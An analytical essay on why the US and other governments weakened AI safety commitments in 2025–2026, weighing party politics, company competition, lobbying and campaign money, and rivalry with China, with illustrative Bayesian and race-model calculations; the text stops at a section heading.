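R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The company let anyone download, modify and sell it. Investors were alarmed partly because they had assumed such models required far more spending on chips.

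Two otherwise useful sources contain mistakes about dates that could make R1 look like a possible cause of the repeal of Biden's order. The White House fact sheet of 23 January says that the order Trump signed "today" revoked Biden's, which would put the repeal three days after R1's release. But that day's order refers to Biden's as already revoked, and Trump reported to Congress in March that he had revoked it on 20 January (the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025)). Meyer's article says that DeepSeek released R1 in December and trained it for less than $6 million, which seems to confuse R1 with the model DeepSeek released that month.

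Given the correct dates, R1's full release almost certainly did not cause the repeal. Somebody must have prepared the list of 78 actions in advance, and Meyer wrote that the administration still seemed "blindsided" by DeepSeek a week later. The November preview and the December model came before the repeal, so someone on the transition team could have had them in mind. But by then Trump had been promising the repeal for about a year.

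### How much the early promise tells us

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of an explanation mean a probability of 75%. For two explanations A and B that can't both be true, the rule is:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

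The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation, however well it fits both.

The party account (A) is that Trump would have repealed the order for party reasons even if DeepSeek had never existed. The DeepSeek account (B) is that he would have kept the order if DeepSeek's models had not appeared. The evidence is the platform promise of July 2024. The numbers that follow are only illustrations.

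If the party account is right, the promise was very likely, with a probability of about 0.9. It wasn't certain, because the platform's passage on AI is only two sentences long and might have covered something else. If the DeepSeek account is right, the promise was less likely, with a probability of about 0.3. It was still possible, because parties make many promises they don't keep, and perhaps DeepSeek led the government to act on one it would otherwise have dropped. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so someone who starts with even odds should end at 3 to 1 in favour of the party account.

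A critic might say that 0.3 is too low, because parties routinely promise to scrap their opponents' orders, whether or not they care enough to do it. If the probability is 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.5, and even odds become only 3 to 2, or 60%. The ratio halves even though the dates haven't changed, because it depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

Political scientists disagree about whether to put numbers on such judgments. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, warn that the probabilities in this kind of research can't be specified unambiguously, but they still find the calculation useful because it can show exactly where scholars disagree. In this example, the disagreement is about how often parties promise repeals that they wouldn't carry out without a further push. Someone could estimate this by going through old platforms and counting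 such promises.

The calculation is also easy to abuse by counting the same evidence several times. The Iowa speech, the platform and the newspaper reports of November 2024 all support the party account, but all three go back to one commitment by one candidate. If each were counted separately and multiplied the odds by 3, together they would multiply the odds by 27. Once we know about the speech, we would largely expect the platform promise on either account, so it should move the odds much less.

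The date of the repeal is stronger evidence than the promise. Trump had said he would act "on day one" and did, as we would expect if party politics drove the decision. For R1's release to have caused the repeal, his staff would have had to notice the model, judge its importance and change the president's plans within hours.

But these tests cannot distinguish party politics from the older rivalry with China. If Republicans promised the repeal in 2024 because they already feared that regulation would help China, the promise would have come just as early as if party politics had driven it. Its probability is perhaps 0.9 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the promise does not change the odds. Neither does the repeal on the first day. Andreessen's remark in the summer of 2024 shows that at least one prominent Trump supporter was already making the argument about China.

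To separate these two accounts, we need evidence about the party's motives before it made the promise. The platform offers a little. Its passage on AI doesn't mention China, though elsewhere the party promised to end China's favourable trade status and stop Chinese purchases of American property. Since the party was willing to name China, the omission slightly favours the party account, but the passage is only two sentences long, so this is weak evidence.

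### Why percentages of blame can mislead

If the causes of the retreat reinforce each other, there may be no single right answer to how much of it each one caused.

Suppose a government's safety policy initially scores 8 out of 10. A new party might then take office, and rivalry with another state might intensify. The scores below are made up.

| | No intensified rivalry | Intensified rivalry |
|---|---|---|
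| No change of party | 8 | 6 |
| Change of party | 7 | 2 |

A change of party alone lowers the score by one point and rivalry alone lowers it by two, but together they lower it by six. This could happen if the new party dislikes the rules but can't justify scrapping most of them until a foreign threat gives it an argument that persuades its opponents.

How many of the six lost points we attribute to the change of party depends only on the order in which we add the causes. If we add the change of party first, the score falls from 8 to 7, so party accounts for one point (17%) and rivalry for the other five. If we add rivalry first, the score falls from 8 to 6, and the change of party then lowers it to 2, so party accounts for four points (67%).

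One common solution is to average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Party gets (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points and rivalry gets (5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3.5, which add up to six. The method treats both causes alike. But three of the six points are lost only when both causes are present, and averaging splits those three equally. That split is a convention for dividing the blame and adds no information about how the causes work.

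The averages are also a poor guide to how much the score would recover if one cause were removed. If the old party returned while the rivalry continued, the score would rise from 2 to 6, a gain of 4 points rather than the 2.5 attributed to party change. If the rivalry ended while the new party stayed in office, the score would rise from 2 to 7, a gain of 5. These gains add up to 9 points, more than the 6 lost, because removing either cause also removes the effect of the combination.

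Both causes are drivers in this example, since the policy would have been different if either one had been absent. But the definition can miss causes when each would have been enough by itself. Suppose the score were 2 with party change alone, 2 with rivalry alone and 2 with both. Removing one cause would then change nothing, so neither would count as a driver, although together they lowered the score by six points. Something like this may be true of Executive Order 14110, if either dislike of Biden's programme or fear of China would have been enough for Republicans to repeal it. In such cases we have to ask what would have happened with neither cause, as well as without each one separately.

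For the United States in 2025, we can observe only what happened with both rivalry and a change of party present. Evidence about the other combinations must come from other countries or other years. Biden's last two years in office are probably the closest thing to rivalry without a change of party, since his administration was already restricting chip exports to China while it kept its AI safety rules.

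## Competition between AI companies as the explanation

The argument that market competition drove the retreat has four premises:

1. Competition pushes each AI company to release models sooner than it otherwise would.
2. Safety duties cost companies time or money.
3. Companies therefore press governments to drop or weaken those duties.
4. That pressure changes what governments decide.

Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. Companies might race but find that the duties cost little to meet, or they might lobby hard without changing policy. The first premise has the most theoretical support. The fourth matters most for explaining what governments did, and it is the hardest to show.

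### Why racers cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or states.

Each of n teams has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

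A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at:

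s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%, compared with 80% for five teams. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. A higher µ also reduces the risk, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

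Information about capabilities increases the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the race is dangerous when it is close and fairly safe when the lead is wide. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that skimped on safety.

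The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no government, so nobody can set a minimum safety level and the teams can't lobby. In the two-team example, each team wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If a regulator forced both teams to take full precautions, each would still win half the time but would never cause a disaster, so its expected payoff would double to 0.5. Both teams should therefore ask for the rule, which is awkward for the four-premise argument.

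Competition alone doesn't explain why AI companies would fight regulation. They also need a reason to oppose a rule that binds everyone. They may expect foreign competitors to escape it, think the danger is exaggerated, or expect other people to bear most of the harm. These reasons are all plausible for AI companies, but they are assumptions beyond competition itself.

Many experts believe that competition is dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts estimated about a 17% chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe. But the definition covered both companies and "state-like actors", so we can't tell from the ratings which kind of race the experts feared.

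### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic has given the clearest first-hand statement of the first premise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026.

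Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributed the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

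In an appendix, Anthropic makes some of its promises depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay as long as necessary to match its competitors' safety if all of them can make such a case. This resembles the race model with public information, in which a leader can risk being careful only when it is far ahead.

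Anthropic also admits in the policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer falls behind reckless ones, "has not yet arisen". Competition changed what the company promised before anyone had been forced to pause.

In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides competition. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. It also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments had put competitiveness and growth first. This reverses the third premise, since Washington's retreat in 2025 helped persuade Anthropic to weaken its own commitment a year later. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting its decision as forced, but the dates fit its account.

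### What safety duties cost

The second premise is weaker than it sounds, at least for the duties that governments imposed. The reporting duties in Biden's executive order were probably a small expense for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Scale's Alexandr Wang declined to say what harm the order did.

Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which include systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs", but it doubted that it could do the same for higher levels. According to RAND, a research organisation, the highest security standard Anthropic discussed, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, isn't currently possible and would probably need help from national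 security agencies.

Rules also burden some companies more than others. A fixed compliance cost hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google, while a mandatory wait before release hurts whichever company is about to release the best model. Companies may also oppose a cheap duty because they expect a more expensive one to follow. The premise would then still hold, but as a claim about companies' fears of future rules, which are harder to check than what they spend on compliance.

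### Two kinds of capture

*Capture* usually means that an industry has bent policy to its own advantage. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it more strictly as industry influence that produces a policy harmful to the public interest. This definition excludes harmful policies that companies had no part in, as well as successful lobbying for good ones.

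In the classic economic version of regulatory capture, established companies want strict rules that keep newcomers out, while in another version they want weak rules or none. If governments' retreat from their AI safety commitments was capture, it was the second kind, but people who allege capture often have the first in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because they depend on dominant companies for technical knowledge. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

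Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Thirteen sessions were with people from American government, research and civil society, three with people at European think tanks and one with a British expert. The interviews were anonymous, and Wei's team didn't approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

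| Route of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or famous people | 7 |
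| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

The experts worried mainly about regulation that was too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most didn't believe American policy already reflected regulatory capture.

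This is decent evidence for the third premise, since informed people agreed that companies were pressing governments hard, but much weaker evidence for the fourth. The counts show which routes the experts considered important, but experts can observe lobbying without knowing whether it changed an official's mind. The interviews also took place a year before the retreat.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view of both companies and governments. They searched news articles about major AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. But journalists write about influence that looks scandalous or successful, so news articles are a poor measure of how often attempts at influence fail.

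Companies also do not all push for the same thing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The executives' views varied widely and became more polarised after ChatGPT was released. Private positions may be more uniform, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

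### Staff and expertise

People who move between government and industry take contacts and knowledge with them. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about how much such moves mattered. Some thought the real problem would come once rules existed, because the people who wrote them would be valuable to the companies.

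Companies also supply knowledge that governments lack. This is useful, but it lets companies choose what officials learn. One formal way to supply it is through public comments, which are written responses to an agency's proposed rule or request for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, their comments should contain a lot of it.

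In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies control over what regulators know. However, trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach regulators through them.

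Citations are not the same as influence, and a company that everyone already regards as the expert may not need them to affect policy. The largest American changes also bypassed the public comment process. Trump revoked Biden's order without any agency having to ask for comments first.

### Campaign money in 2026

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

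Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

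AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count that Stan cites. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that they also spent money on state races, mostly in eight states including California, Texas and Florida.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and estimates of what opposing groups spent to support him range from $13 million to $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told both companies he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

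After that the committees grew cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that anger about data centres had helped them.

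These results count against the idea that AI companies can buy the legislature they want. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But campaign money can also have effects beyond close races. A candidate who was going to win anyway may remember who helped, and a legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may decide to write bills on other subjects. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates according to their views on technology, and an expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

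Leading the Future didn't exist when Trump repealed Biden's order, Britain renamed its institute or the G7 leaders left out "safety", so it can't explain those changes. Because companies funded committees on both sides, their rivalry partly cancelled out the pressure on politicians.

### Lobbying also grew in 2023

Lobbying on AI increased in 2023, when governments were making many safety commitments. If lobbying weakens such commitments, there should have been less of it then. The number of American lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% that year, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Europe, 77% of registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

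Companies hire lobbyists when a rule looks likely, so lobbying rises before strict laws as well as weak ones. Companies also wanted things from government. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive testified before Congress and separately warned of the risk of human extinction from AI. That July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Several experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought such promises set the agenda for regulation by offering officials a ready-made standard. One suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

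The direction of lobbying matters more than the amount. Anyone who explains the shift by competition also has to identify what changed after 2023, because companies were already competing fiercely. Kraus describes Google's "code red" over ChatGPT and Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, both from the months before the first promises. More money was at stake by 2025, so the pressure may have grown. But if competition were the only cause, commitments would probably have loosened gradually, and in Washington the break came on a single day in January.

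### France and Mistral

France's change of position in 2023 is the best evidence for the fourth premise. In 2022, the French government proposed extending the EU's planned AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for those models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete in the "global race of AI".

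In between, the French company Mistral had joined the competition, raising €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that if complying with the AI Act cost too much, the law "could kill Mistral". Kraus, who gives this account, points out that Trump's election in 2024 can't explain a change that came a year earlier.

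Macron was president throughout, so a change of government can't explain France's new position either. He had supported start-ups since 2017, but that alone hadn't stopped France from proposing the rules. The new factor was a national champion, a company that a government protects in the hope that it will compete abroad on the country's behalf. O's career shows how the company's worries could reach ministers, although Kraus doesn't report what O said to them or whether it changed their minds.

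The case is not conclusive. ChatGPT also appeared between the two French positions, and it would have shown any government how much money was at stake. Germany and Italy took the same position as France, although Mistral was not a German or Italian company. France also wanted a European competitor to the American companies, so its motive was partly national.

France also got only part of what it wanted. The EU adopted rules for general-purpose models in 2024. One of Wei and colleagues' European experts said industry had pressed for a wide exemption for open-source models and for higher computing thresholds. The final law excuses some open-source developers from keeping technical documentation. The pressure appears to have changed a government's position and perhaps some details of the law, but it didn't prevent the law from being adopted.

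### Two bills in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Both bills dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and most of the leading American AI companies had their headquarters in California in both years. If pressure from these companies explains the veto, it should also have stopped SB 53, unless they objected to it less.

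SB 1047 would have required safety measures from developers and exposed them to lawsuits if their models caused severe harm. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their own frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and several competitors already had such frameworks, and Anthropic counts the law among the successes of its voluntary policy. This fits the suggestion that large companies accept rules that turn their existing practice into law.

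Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had already urged him to reject the bill, arguing that there was little evidence of mass harm from advanced models and that the bill could damage American competitiveness. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both and compares such arguments to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. It also reports that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies.

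An argument that suits companies can still be sincere. Newsom vetoed a bill that imposed safety measures and signed one that made companies disclose what they know. He could have made both decisions because he wanted more evidence or because he wanted to spare companies expense, so we can't infer his motive from the decisions alone. Records of who met his staff, and of what changed between drafts, might show which it was.

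### The companies ask for a slowdown

In 2026 some companies behaved as the race model predicts they will when a regulator is available. Early in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that without regulation, no company could slow down alone, as Semafor reported. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him.

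Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

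Sacks meant the classic kind of capture, in which leading companies use rules to keep others out. The waiting period doesn't fit that charge well, because it would first delay whichever company had the strongest model and give the others time to catch up. Outside testing fits better because small companies would find it harder to afford, although Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Sacks had also opposed such rules for years, and Wei and colleagues warn that people in industry sometimes make self-serving accusations of capture.

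Anthropic's draft bill raises a different suspicion, that regulatory capture may have produced weak rules, even though Anthropic was the company best known for wanting strong ones. Politico published the draft in October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

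These calls contradict the third premise in its simple form, since the heads of the leading companies were asking for duties. They have also given little support to the fourth so far, because by early December American testing was still voluntary and none of the proposals had become law. Three months is a short time in Congress, so 2027 will be a better test. If legislators override state laws but leave out the power to block training, the companies will save money without accepting that restraint, which would be much stronger evidence of capture than anything in Amodei's plan.

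## Rivalry with China as the explanation

A national law can make every AI company in a country meet the same safety duties, so that none falls behind the others by being careful. No one can impose such a law on both the United States and China. To slow a race between them, the two governments would have to reach an agreement, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

Market competition and rivalry with China also involve different competitors and stakes. OpenAI's closest competitors, Anthropic and Google, are also American, so the country's position doesn't change when one overtakes another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the real race is mostly among such companies. They are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well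 as people. A company that loses the race may lose customers and investors, whereas officials worry that losing would weaken their country in war, espionage and diplomacy. Tim Scott, a Republican senator, said at a hearing in December 2026 that the race was "not simply about market share" but about American sovereignty (Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026)).

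People mean different things by winning the AI race. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory, for which a country would guard its best systems closely, from economic victory, which is more like securing oil. The difference matters for chip sales to China.

### The argument for dropping the rules

Officials who want fewer rules argue, roughly, that the country that leads in AI will gain lasting power over the others, that safety rules slow the leader down, and that China will not accept similar limits. They conclude that the United States has to drop its rules or risk losing its lead. This conclusion also depends on an assumption they rarely state, that rushing is less dangerous than coming second.

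In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and collects examples of the thinking behind it. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". On the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website, officials write that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards".

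Republicans and Democrats both want the United States to lead China in AI, but they disagree about whether safety rules get in the way. Republicans warn of overreach, while Democrats tend to say that well-designed rules can help American companies.

Companies were using the argument before the retreat. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked hostility between countries. One of them, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, treated China as an example of too much regulation and warned senators against adopting its rules. By January 2025, when David Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order, China had instead become an example of too little regulation.

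### How long a lead lasts

Recent figures give little reason to expect a lasting lead in AI models. Abiri cites Stanford figures from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Gaps on a test shrink as both sides approach full marks, so the MMLU figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up. Still, American companies could not keep a long lead even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and almost twelve times its private investment in AI.

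The American advantage in chips may last longer. In December 2025, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that China matched or surpassed the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, but that the American lead in AI hardware was large and growing. If he is right, the lead depends mostly on who can buy the chips, and repealing reporting duties does not protect it.

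A better argument for a lasting lead is that AI could speed up AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how each generation of systems might help build a stronger one faster, until some system far exceeds human ability. A country that was a few months ahead when this began might stay ahead permanently. Nobody can rule this out, and it would make every month valuable. But developers would also understand their systems least during those months.

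### How much testing slows a release

Biden's reporting duties should hardly have delayed anything, since no release had to wait for approval.

The closest thing to a federal waiting period is the voluntary 30 days of early access in Trump's order of June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. At that rate, a 30-day delay would mean giving up a 10% to 19% increase in task size. The loss wouldn't accumulate across models, because a company can train the next model while officials examine the current one.

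Even that figure is probably too high for a race between states, because the country's own security agencies have the model during those 30 days, before the public and foreign customers get it. The company loses a month of sales, so this kind of delay is mainly a problem of market competition, even when people describe it as one of national security.

Stricter rules could slow AI development more. Dario Amodei proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would slow research itself. China's first rules for generative AI delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months in 2023. Once companies knew what paperwork regulators wanted, approval took weeks for most leading Chinese models.

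Abiri goes further and argues that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation, but much of his evidence comes from other industries. He presents as early data on AI a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. He also notes that American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9. That is a good result for medicines, but two AI models could overtake each other several times during a ten-month wait. His figures support light, predictable testing much more than licensing.

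### What China has done

China already had binding rules for AI when Sacks claimed that it would not restrain its companies. Since August 2023, Chinese companies offering generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered, according to a report that Abiri cites.

China has since added plans and diplomacy:

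- In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, to prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the same session he urged them to master advanced chips.
- The government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of 2025 called for tiered safety governance, and also for sharing open-source AI across borders, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).
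- In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Its main strategy for using AI across the economy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI at all (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).
- In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. At a Geneva summit that month, a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models, as Tanner and colleagues report.

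China doesn't appear to have abandoned all restraint, but these measures aren't good evidence of restraint at the frontier, and none of them commits China to stop if a model proves dangerous. The 2023 rules mostly control what models tell the public and don't cover systems that a company or an army uses internally. Regulators also softened those rules before they took effect, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. Reuters took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. A cooperation organisation requires little of China and may increase its influence.

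Researchers who doubt that China is racing cite its goals and spending more than its safety rules. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. Transformer reports that Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. But Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that relying entirely on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer chips and less money. Some of China's apparent restraint may therefore come from scarcity, and it could end if China gets more chips.

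What American officials say could also end China's restraint on AI, so those who expect China not to hold back may be helping to make that happen. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration opened its AI plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

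### What a failure would cost the leader

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the other side may win, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of what they have built. In the last case, the leader's head start would be useless because the uncontrolled system would be its own.

Suppose a government values a safe victory at 1, and both losing to China and losing control of AI at 0. This is about as hostile to China as a government could be, since it treats a safe Chinese victory as no better than losing control. Suppose also that without safety rules, its country has an 80% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control. The expected value of the race is then 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If rules lower the chance of finishing first to 78% and the chance of losing control to 5%, the expected value rises to 0.78 × 0.95 = 0.741.

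In this example, the rules are worth having even though they make victory less likely, as long as they cut the chance of finishing first by no more than about four percentage points. The numbers are invented, and a sceptic can reply that testing wouldn't halve the risk or that the risk was tiny to begin with. But either reply is a claim about how dangerous AI is, and fear of China isn't evidence about that.

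Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He said a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous systems arrived, while a country in a close race couldn't. Close races are also the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if the leader does slow down at that point, and if China neither attacks first nor refuses the terms. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligent system would do what people want. Aschenbrenner's plan doesn't require anyone to scrap safety duties in the meantime, and a government that means to slow down later will need people who know how to test models.

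Some safety measures even protect the U.S. lead. A rival can catch up immediately by stealing a model's weights, and Biden's order required companies to report how they protected theirs. In CyberScoop's *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025), Amit Elazari, the head of a policy intelligence company, welcomed Washington's turn away from safety but still considered cybersecurity important for preventing theft.

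Rivalry with China helps explain why Howard Lutnick kept the American AI safety institute's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons in 2025, but not why he left out loss of control over AI, which would threaten the country leading in AI first.

### Abiri's charge and the reply

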